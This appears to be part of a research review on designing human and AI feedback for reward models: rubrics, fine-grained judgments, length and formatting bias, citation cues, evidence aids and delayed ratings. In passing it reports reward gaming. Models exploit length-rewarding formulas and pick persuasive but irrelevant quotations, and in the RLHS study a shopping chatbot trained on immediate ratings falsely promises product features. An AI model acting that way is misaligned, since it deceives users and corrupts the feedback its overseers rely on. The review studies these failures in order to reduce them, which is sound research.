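Each rater saw the question, the passages, a human-written answer for reference and one answer from the model. The rater highlighted each error and chose its type. If a statement contradicted the passages, the rater also recorded the sentence that proved it wrong. The rater then listed any missing information and rewrote the answer to fix the problems. The researchers grouped the errors into three categories.

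| Category | Unit | Agreement between two raters | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

Raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues chose units that raters did agree on. The agreement percentages do not correct for chance. Raters marked 75% of answers as incomplete, for example, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. If a passage was both irrelevant and false, raters marked it only as irrelevant, so the factual category misses some false statements.

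The researchers trained a separate reward model for each category. The relevance model gives +1 to each part of a sentence it considers free of errors and −1 to the others, and the factual model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers, ranked by how much of the information in the rater's corrected version each one covered. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the total reward is

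$$R = 0.3\sum_i r_i + 0.5\sum_j f_j + 0.3\,c$$

where r and f are the +1 or −1 scores for relevance and factual accuracy, and c is the completeness score. The language model receives the first two kinds of reward as it finishes each part of the answer, so it gets a clearer signal about which part was wrong.

This formula can reward length too. A relevant sentence with no internal commas or semicolons gains 0.8 if it is true and loses only 0.2 if it is false, so adding one raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being true. A false sentence with two relevant parts still gains 0.1. In practice, the relevance model limited this by marking about half of all sentence parts as faulty. When Wu and colleagues removed it, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the passages. Raising the model's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers 24% shorter, and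 lowering it to 0.2 made them 11% longer.

For comparison, the same raters also gave overall preferences between four answers to each question, judging all six pairs. They considered every error they could find but didn't mark any. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. That is true per question, but in six minutes a rater either marked and corrected one answer or made six comparisons. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

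Raters then judged answers from the trained models on 200 new questions. The model trained on separate judgments made fewer factual errors and fewer errors of relevance than the one trained on holistic preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Raters preferred its answers overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other model's on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

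Separate judgments also did better in an automatic test, with 81.6% of sentences free of factual errors compared with 78.1%. But the test used the factual reward model for scoring, and one of the two language models had been trained to score well on it. The experiment also changed several things at once, including the categories, the location of the feedback and the number of answers rated. A side experiment on toxic language isolated the location of the feedback, using an existing toxicity detector in place of raters. Scoring each sentence instead of only the finished text lowered average toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081.

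### Rubrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026

More recent work replaces fixed categories with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that is often written for one prompt. A language model usually scores each response against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward in training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two such methods from 2025, Rubrics as Rewards and RLCF, and extends the approach to long research reports, which have no answer key.

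In their system, each criterion has a title, a description and a weight. A language model scores the report from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Averaging does not automatically reward a report for making more claims, but a criterion such as "covers the topic thoroughly" still can.

Having experts write a rubric for every question would be too expensive, so Lv and colleagues trained a model to write them. They collected more than 5,000 questions with two reports each, and at least three of their 16 experts chose the better report in each pair. The model's reward was +1 if the experts' choice scored higher under its rubric and −1 if it did not. The reward also included a language model's rating of the rubric's quality and a penalty for incorrect formatting.

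This reintroduces holistic preferences at an earlier stage. The experts chose whole reports for qualities such as usefulness, coherence and completeness. If they leaned towards longer reports, a rubric that rewarded length would have matched their choices more often and scored higher. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, but not those with less obvious errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues face the same risk because they weighted their general criteria to match human preferences. Either team could test for this bias by running the finished rubrics on conflict pairs.

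More detailed criteria do not always help when the rater is a language model. In one comparison in *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), giving each answer one simple score produced better training data than pairwise scoring with fine-grained guidelines.

Language models now label reasoning steps too, with people checking a sample. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search for information and answer questions. The researchers checked 50 step-by-step attempts by hand and agreed with the labeling model on 84% of the labels. A second audit compared the labeling model's labels with a frontier model's. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeler had to decide whether a passage of thought added "new useful information".

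## Whether separate judgments reduce the pull of surface cues

The case for splitting a preference into narrower questions rests on three premises. A rater asked whether a particular statement is true will look at that statement instead of the layout. Answering each narrow question takes less effort than judging a whole response. A scoring rule fixed in advance stops an attractive layout from making up for a false date.

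All three can hold for the New Orleans pair, but only if someone chooses the question well. "Does the answer put the signing before the battle?" tests directly for the error, and a rater can answer it in seconds. "Does the answer explain how the battle affected the treaty?" is just as narrow and quick, but it favours the wrong answer.

### Directing raters' attention

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small experiment with 15 experienced raters and 20 prompts. One group chose the response they preferred. A second group first assessed each response against a five-point quality specification. For the third group, four experienced raters wrote four to eight tests per prompt to check whether a response was accurate and stuck to the documents the model had retrieved. Raters in this group answered the tests before choosing.

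| Before choosing, raters | Agreement | Kappa | Prompts with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no extra task | 71% | 0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| Applied the quality specification | 80% | 0.32 | 7 of 20 |
| Answered tests written for the prompt | 86% | 0.52 | 11 of 20 |

The numbers are consistent with groups of five raters, with agreement measured as the average share who sided with the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69% on that measure, so the raters with no extra task agreed barely more than chance would predict. The improvement is large, but it is based on only about 100 choices per group.

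Raters who answered the tests chose the response that passed the most of them in 89% of cases. The tests may have guided their choices, or some raters may have formed a preference first and answered the tests to match. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not compare the choices with independently established correct answers, so the experiment cannot show which group judged best.

Another result supports the idea that specific questions change what raters attend to. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from crowdworkers who had checked the outputs for listed errors and from others who had not seen the list. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors. But raters who dislike an output may also mark more errors in it, which would raise the correlation too. Even with a list, raters can only give weight to the errors they find.

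### Why finer judgments agree more

A single overall score is especially unreliable for a long text. *LongEval* (2023) gives guidelines for judging whether summaries of long documents are faithful to their sources. In one comparison, scoring finer units such as clauses cut the standard deviation between raters' scores from 18.5 to 6.8.

Averaging accounts for some of that fall. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each rater misjudges a random 10% of them. On a 100-point scale, the raters' scores will then have a standard deviation of about 6.7, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If all the raters instead accept the same two false clauses because they sound confident, and make no other mistakes, their scores will be identical and 10 points too high.

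A related method judges how much important content a summary includes. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), raters break a human-written reference summary into atomic content units, which are single factual statements, and then mark which of these appear in the machine-written summary. The score is

$$f = \frac{\text{units matched}}{\text{units in the reference}}$$

*PreSumm* (2025) credits this method with better agreement between raters and describes the resulting dataset, which has more than 22,000 summary-level judgments of 28 systems. News articles make up the largest part, and their references contain about 11 units each. A rater can check each unit by reading two short texts, without searching for information or judging style.

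The method leaves little room for headings or a confident tone to affect the score, but length still can. As *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) notes, the scores measure recall, or how much of the reference the summary covers. If one summary covers 5 of 10 units in 60 words and another covers 7 in 120 words, the longer one scores 70% and the shorter one 50%, even if the longer one's extra words include a false claim.

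Conventional ratings of summaries also tend to rise with length. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2019 finding that ratings of several qualities, including informativeness, correlated with length. The 2019 researchers suggested adjusting the ratings for length, though that would also penalise summaries that need the extra words.

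Matching units also assumes that the reference is a good standard. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers rate human-written references alongside outputs from four models, and the crowdworkers gave the references the lowest quality scores. They may have undervalued plain writing, or the references may have been poor.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji came closest to testing whether a separate question reduces the effect of length. They had raters compare the same deliberately flawed answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each quality. The table compares the short correct answers with long ones that contained several minor errors.

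| Judge and question | Short, correct | Long, several minor errors | Implied chance of choosing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, overall | 970 | 1032 | 41% |
| Crowdworkers, accuracy only | 963 | 1036 | 40% |
| Graduates, overall | 1029 | 1024 | 51% |
| Graduates, accuracy only | 1040 | 1044 | 49% |
| GPT-4, overall | 1096 | 1206 | 35% |
| GPT-4, accuracy only | 1158 | 993 | 72% |

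Adding the long correct answers and the short faulty ones gives the two weights used earlier. With the separate question, GPT-4's surface weight for length fell from 2.13 to 0.51, while its weight for correctness barely changed, from 1.50 to 1.46.

When the crowdworkers judged accuracy alone, the weight they gave surface cues fell only from 0.58 to 0.43, and they still leaned towards longer answers. The weight they gave correctness fell from 0.22 to 0.01, so correct answers had almost no advantage. They rated short answers with several major errors (955) about as accurate as short correct ones (963).

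One likely reason is that GPT-4 could compare many of the claims with what it had learned in training, while a crowdworker who didn't know a fact had to look it up, which took just as long when the question was narrower. GPT-4 also answered each question in a separate query, while the human raters judged all three qualities in one interface, so their impression of one could influence their judgment of the others.

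The check takes less time overall if the question writer does it for all the raters. Suppose a specialist spends five minutes confirming the treaty date and writing "Does the answer put the signing before the battle?" Ten raters can then answer in 20 seconds each, which brings the total to just over eight minutes. If each rater had to look up the date, the same ten judgments would take 20 minutes. The project can also reuse the question for every new answer to that prompt. But if the specialist gets the date wrong, all ten raters will repeat the mistake and agree with one another.

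Tests written by a language model are less dependable. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used their own model as the judge, tests written for each prompt identified the better response less often than a fixed set of general tests, particularly on harder examples.

### How the scoring rule can bring length back

GPT-4's preference for long answers reappeared when it judged helpfulness. The long answers with several minor errors had a rating of 1248 and the short correct ones 1009, which implies that GPT-4 would choose the faulty answer 80% of the time. Part of this preference is reasonable, because Wu and Aji's definition of helpfulness included the response's depth.

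Averaging the accuracy and helpfulness ratings gives the faulty long answer 1120.5 and the correct short one 1083.5, so the faulty one wins again. Helpfulness would outweigh accuracy even though the project asked about them separately. To prevent this, the project could compare helpfulness only between answers that have both passed the accuracy check.

A stricter rule can leave many pairs undecided. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied how the wording and scoring of rubrics affect agreement between people and AI raters. They counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. Under this rule, the plain, correct New Orleans answer would not beat the polished, wrong one, because it would score lower on formatting. In their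 study, conservative rules like this tended to lower agreement between people and AI raters, as did more complex criteria.

### Halo effects between criteria

Separate questions help less if a halo effect makes all the answers reflect one impression. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a 1920 paper by Thorndike and cites a broader definition from 1981, under which any correlation between two independent qualities counts. The broader definition is hard to apply because qualities of a text are rarely independent. Careful writers tend to be both clearer and more accurate, so even perfect raters' scores would correlate somewhat.

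*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated machine-written literature surveys, which are long reviews of the research on a topic. Twenty-two experts with PhD-level training in nine fields made 1,100 comparisons between surveys in their own fields. The researchers ranked the systems that wrote them separately on outline, content and references. The experts' preferences on content matched their preferences on outline 69.4% of the time, but their preferences on references only 55.6% of the time.

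Guo and colleagues suggest that section titles and headings influenced the experts' judgments of content. They argue that if the experts had judged content in isolation, those judgments would have matched their judgments of the other two qualities at similar rates, close to chance. This claim is too strong, because a system that organises its material well may also explain it better. But the experts' workload makes it more plausible that headings influenced them. They spent about 14 hours in total, including a second task, which leaves at most 46 seconds for each pair. At 250 words a minute, they could read fewer than 200 words in that time, so the headings were probably among the few things they had time to take in.

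One remedy is to collect each judgment in a separate task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes evidence that this makes ratings of different qualities less correlated. But a rater who judges only accuracy can still see the formatting.

A project can measure that influence by showing one group of raters the plain version of an answer and another group the polished version, with identical facts, and asking both only about accuracy. If the average rating is 3.4 out of 5 for the plain version and 4.1 for the polished one, presentation has added 0.7 points to a score that should not depend on it. The project can also change only the date and ask about clarity. If clarity ratings drop when the date is wrong, accuracy is influencing judgments of clarity.

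### Lawyers using rubrics and comparisons

JudgmentBench, the study of legal work by Yang and colleagues, is the largest direct test of the two formats. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting a reply to a summary judgment brief, from a private collection made by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

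Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the pieces. For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces with a rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating formats from one task to the next. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for particular elements and deductions for faults such as invented facts. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

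| Result | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that favoured the better piece (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The comparisons clearly recovered the intended order better, but the rank correlations make the gap look larger than it was for individual lawyers, because pooling turns a modest individual advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. Each pair of quality levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time.

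Pooling does the same for a shared bias. The better piece was nearly always the longer one, so a lawyer who chose by length alone would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. The short times suggest that some lawyers may have relied on cues like this. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read 480 words in 1.92 minutes, but in half of the comparisons the two pieces differed in length by at least 595 words. Lawyers saw each piece in two comparisons, though, so they did not have to read everything twice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons may have been fast partly because lawyers took shortcuts such as favouring the longer piece.

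They estimated the role of length from the follow-up described earlier, which made the lower-quality piece the longer one. Let Q be the advantage that remains when length is balanced and L the part associated with length:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage (interval roughly 44% to 94%).

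This does not prove that the lawyers were biased. Yang and colleagues had asked for completeness and depth, which take words, so a preference for the longer piece could have been a preference for better analysis. The model may also have added useful points in the new versions, which were much longer. If the excellent piece had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the researchers aimed for a new intermediate piece of 3,000. The equations count any benefit from those added points as an effect of length.

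The study also does not rule out length bias, since the figures would be the same if the lawyers had merely been impressed by longer documents. Telling length bias from real improvement would require testing padding that adds no analysis, or independently checking what the longer versions had gained. The lawyers also never scored the lengthened pieces with the rubrics, so the study cannot show which format was less sensitive to length. The equations imply that, with length balanced, comparisons would favour the better piece 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But the rubric figure comes from the original pieces, in which length and quality were correlated.

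The rubrics may have performed poorly because of their particular criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared pieces of different quality on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria matched the six intended qualities, but they mainly covered completeness. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a deadline, a thorough discussion and a passing reference earn the same point. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank legal work, but weaker evidence against separate judgments in general.

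Deductions caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. The average positive points it gave rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent pieces came last. As with error marking, fixed deductions can penalise length even when the extra material is good. For the human lawyers, removing the deductions made little difference.

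### Comparing answers one quality at a time

JudgmentBench changed two things at once. Lawyers using its rubrics answered many questions instead of one, and they scored each piece alone instead of comparing it with another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied only whether pieces were scored alone or compared. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, using the same five qualities, including composition and brush technique.

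The experts' rankings agreed more when the researchers derived them from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of each.

This suggests that some of the rubrics' weakness in JudgmentBench came from scoring each piece on its own. A project can ask raters "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which is easier to read?" as separate comparisons, as Wu and Aji did. Comparisons cannot show whether either answer is good enough, so Zhao and colleagues used ratings the experts agreed on to place the results on a common scale. Paintings have no correct answers, and the study did not measure surface cues.

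### Why higher agreement may hide more bias

Suppose a project replaces its overall preference with a list of yes/no questions, mostly about whether an answer covers some topic. The results below are invented and based on the assumption that 80% of ordinary pairs are aligned.

| Result | Overall preference | Yes/no questions about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on aligned pairs | 92% | 97% |
| Correct on conflict pairs | 58% | 45% |
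| Correct on ordinary work | 85% | 87% |
| Agreement between two raters | 78% | 85% |
| Surface weight | 1.06 | 1.84 |

Raters agree more often and accuracy on ordinary work improves, but the wrong answer now wins more than half of the conflict pairs because the questions have given every rater the same reason to prefer the fuller answer. A project should test its actual questions and scoring rule on conflict pairs before adopting a new format.

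JudgmentBench also shows that agreement among raters is weak evidence that a format measures the intended quality. When several lawyers scored the same piece with a rubric, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442, yet the rubric scores barely recovered the intended order.

### Matching the format to the task

Separate judgments suit tasks where someone can write down in advance what would make an answer wrong, and where raters can check for those errors. Examples include questions about treaty dates or drug doses, and summaries of a supplied document.

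For legal memos or strategic advice, a list of required elements may miss the quality of the reasoning. Specialists would probably rank this work better by comparing whole answers, with a separate check for false statements. If possible, the project should also compare answers of similar length, or include pairs in which the weaker answer is longer.

An overall comparison is often enough when the goal is to learn which of two accurate replies sounds warmer. Adding an accuracy score in that case would take more time and give raters another place to record the same impression.

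## Giving raters evidence, sources and tests

Raters can quickly answer a narrow question such as "Does the answer put the signing before the battle?" only because the question writer has already looked up the date. A project can instead show raters the evidence needed to settle the question alongside the two answers and let them judge.

| Aid | Example | What the rater still has to do | How it can mislead |
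|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "Signed 24 December 1814; battle 8 January 1815" | Compare it with each answer | It contains an error, and every rater repeats it |
| Search results | Five links about the Treaty of Ghent | Choose a page and read it | The page covers a different event |
| Exact quotation | One sentence from an archive about the signing | Decide whether it supports the claim | The words are accurate but beside the point |
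| Runnable code and tests | A program, a place to run it and test cases | Run it and judge the result | The tests miss the case that fails |
| Known consequences | Whether a recommended television had the feature the buyer needed | Rate the advice again | The outcome was a matter of luck |

Giving raters evidence, sources and tests often makes them more accurate, but hardly anyone has measured whether it also reduces the influence of length, polish and confident tone on their ratings.

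A reference answer comes closest to showing raters which answer to choose. It works best as a bare list of facts, written before anyone has seen the answers being compared. If it is 150 words of polished prose, raters may favour whichever answer looks more like it.

### Early systems that quoted their sources

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected passages from the web and cited them in its answers, so raters could compare an answer with the passages instead of doing their own research. They preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) attached exact quotations to its answers. Raters found the answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a more open set.

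These figures measure the quality of the answers, not how much the quotations helped the raters. WebGPT's developers also warned that a model could pick passages because people would find them convincing. In the New Orleans case, a model could defend the long answer by quoting a reliable source's statement that the United States ratified the treaty in February 1815. The quotation would be exact and true, but it would not give the date of the signing.

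### Nine ways to show a fact-checker's work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output help raters. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct. People from Prolific, not selected for fact-checking skill, then judged the sentences and could search the web. Without an aid, they were right 75.1% of the time. The earlier figure of 2.4 minutes per sentence comes from this group.

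The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected exact quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that reached the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. Unaided raters did better on those 280, with a majority vote that was right on 71.3%.

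The team then divided a pool of raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no aid, and each of the others saw a different part of the fact-checker's output. The table gives the results for the 280 hard sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
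|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations and reasoning but no verdict (two groups) | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Lower |
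| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

Quotations probably raised accuracy by six points. The paper's appendix gives the unaided accuracy as 67.3%, which fits the breakdown in the last two columns. One chart caption gives it as 69.3%, which would make the gain four points.

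Search results with quotations were the only aid that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right. But their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for raters with no aid. This is over-reliance, in which people follow an assistant when they would have done better alone.

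The formulas for the surface weight can measure this effect if sentences the AI judged correctly replace aligned pairs and sentences it misjudged replace conflict pairs. The pull towards the AI's verdict is then 0.22 with no aid, 0.38 with quotations, and 1.01 with quotations, reasoning and verdict. It is above zero even without an aid because the sentences the AI misjudged were also harder for people. The weight for correctness in the same three conditions is 0.69, 0.96 and 0.81. Quotations therefore improved accuracy mainly by increasing the weight for correctness, while adding the reasoning and verdict mostly made raters more likely to agree with the AI.

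Raters in every group could search for themselves, so a list of links may have saved them little work. A quotation also saves them from choosing a page and finding the relevant passage. Yet all the aids made raters slower, and search results on their own slowed them most. Raters may have made checks they would otherwise have skipped, or they may just have had more to read. A project that adds quotations should therefore allow more time per item.

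### Bonuses and practice

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Unaided accuracy on the hard sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. Among raters offered the bonus, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with quotations, which could also be chance. Raters offered the bonus still relied too much on a verdict shown with its reasoning.

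The benefit of quotations also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later wave with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the hard ones. On the hard sentences, quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice is the most likely reason for the improvement, since many of the raters had done similar tasks between waves, though weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. A project should therefore retest an aid every few months, separately on new and experienced raters.

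Quotations were most valuable when the team used them only where the AI's confidence was low. The team took a majority vote of raters on those 280 sentences and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. Overall accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with votes from unaided raters, and 91.3% with votes from raters who saw quotations. But the votes with quotations came from a later round open to earlier participants, so practice may explain some of the gain over unaided raters. The team also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which tends to inflate the combined accuracy.

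### Citations as surface cues

Sources help raters only if they read them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,650 votes from visitors who compared answers from models that could search the web. Answers with more citations were more likely to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so an increase of one unit on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

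For about 800 conversations, the researchers then used language models to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so visitors rewarded the two kinds almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A row of links can thus work as a surface cue, since a rater can see it without opening the pages. For example, the long New Orleans answer could cite three pages about the battle that don't include the date the negotiators signed the treaty.

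These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also have been better researched. An automated process assigned the labels and could have made mistakes. Even so, the near-equal coefficients are hard to explain if most visitors were checking the sources.

Researchers seem to be more demanding than Search Arena's raters. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 20,000 votes on answers to scientific questions. The first phase involved 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Raters favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavored those with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039), and length mattered less than in Search Arena (0.141 compared with 0.334).

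Both sites showed citations, so the presence of sources doesn't explain why length had a weaker effect on SciArena. SciArena's raters had more expertise, its questions were different, and it removed headings and bullet points from the answers. The type of question alone can make a large difference. When Search Arena users asked for a simple fact, the coefficient for length was only 0.156.

The measured effects of citations and length also depend on the statistical controls. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, whose raters could open the cited papers. It separated the number of citations from the variety of sources and controlled for how much unique content each answer had. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase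 in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Length had no significant effect. SciArena's own analysis found small positive effects for both length and the number of citations.

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four language models that could not open the papers, and at least two of them strongly favoured longer answers. This would be expected if access to sources weakened the effect of length, but the judges with access were human, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access. That would require two groups of human raters, only one of which could open the papers.

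A project can make citations less useful as a cue by removing them from both answers and showing the quoted passages in a separate panel, in the same format for each answer. It can then ask raters whether each passage supports the claim, which they cannot answer by counting links.

### Running the code

Running a program is usually a faster way to find out whether it works than reading it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where visitors compare two programs by running them. A visitor describes a task, two anonymous models write code for it, and the site runs both programs in isolation from other systems. Before voting, the visitor can click through the resulting web page or game, edit the code and run it again. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that visitors do not favour the faster model.

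In five months, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two exchanges in which code had run. These votes therefore cannot show how people would have voted after only reading the code.

Zhuo and colleagues did make that comparison for AI judges, asking 15 models to predict the human votes with and without screenshots and other output from the programs. Thirteen predicted better with the output. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The output evidently contained information that mattered to the voters. But the test counts each vote as the correct answer, so it cannot show that running the code led people to choose the program with fewer errors.

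Running code can also introduce new surface cues. A shopping page may have attractive colours and smooth animations but charge the wrong total. Someone who only looks at the page will miss the error, just as a reader of the long New Orleans answer may miss the date.

Test cases can help raters catch errors, but a few simple ones may not be enough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater had written. Suppose a program fails on 5% of possible inputs. It will pass four randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, and it takes about 60 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Simple tests catch fewer errors than random ones when the errors occur only with unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a very large number.

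Someone other than the rater should write the tests from the task description, before seeing either program. The rater should see each input with the expected and actual output, because a rater who sees only "all tests passed" may accept that verdict without asking what the tests covered.

### Rating advice after the outcome is known

Sometimes the evidence does not exist until the user has acted on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with chatbots that give shopping advice. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, a chatbot that falsely promises 8K may get a high score.

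Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The simulation then reveals whether the product meets the customer's needs before a judge compares the chatbots' service. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by exaggerating. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is imperfect.

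A language model played both the customer and the judge during training, so that part of the work provides no evidence about human raters. But the researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it, and all participants gave a second rating.

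| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A decision was worth −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, 0 if the participant bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable and cheap. The chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them could not have told which chatbot gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision.

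Learning the outcome clearly changed what people thought of the advice. It is less clear that a pleasing manner then influenced them less, because the two chatbots also made different claims about the products. A study could test this by keeping the claims the same and varying only how confidently the chatbot makes them.

Delayed ratings suit advice whose results appear soon, such as a recipe or instructions for installing software. They are less suitable where luck affects the result, because raters may reward foolish investment advice that happened to make money or penalize sensible advice that happened to lose it.

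### Higher accuracy without a lower surface weight

Evidence can make raters more accurate without weakening their preference for polish. A quotation about the treaty gives raters a strong reason to choose the short New Orleans answer, which raises c, the weight for correctness. But it gives them no reason to care less about headings, so they may still choose the more polished answer as often as before when both answers are correct or the quotation does not settle the question.

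No published experiment seems to have measured how length or tone affects preference labels with and without this kind of aid. Jain and colleagues came closest to a suitable design by giving different aids to separate groups judging the same sentences. But they did not vary how the sentences were written, and they had raters judge single sentences instead of choosing between answers.

A project can run the missing test by randomly assigning raters to three groups that judge the same aligned and conflict pairs. The first group gets no aid. The second gets a quotation that settles the question, and the third gets one of the same length, from an equally respectable source, that does not settle it. The third group shows whether an official-looking panel affects raters regardless of what it contains. The results below are invented.

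| Aid | Aligned pairs correct | Conflict pairs correct | All pairs correct | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 58% | 75% | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Quotation that settles the question | 97% | 83% | 90% | 2.53 | 0.95 |
| Quotation that does not | 93% | 57% | 75% | 1.43 | 1.15 |

The useful quotation raises accuracy by 15 points but hardly changes the surface weight, s. The labels are still much better for training, because a reward model fitted to them would add just over a third as much for polish as for correctness, compared with three quarters without the quotation. But between two correct answers, the model would still predict that raters choose the more polished one 72% of the time, compared with 74% before. Reducing that figure would require another measure as well, such as an instruction about formatting.

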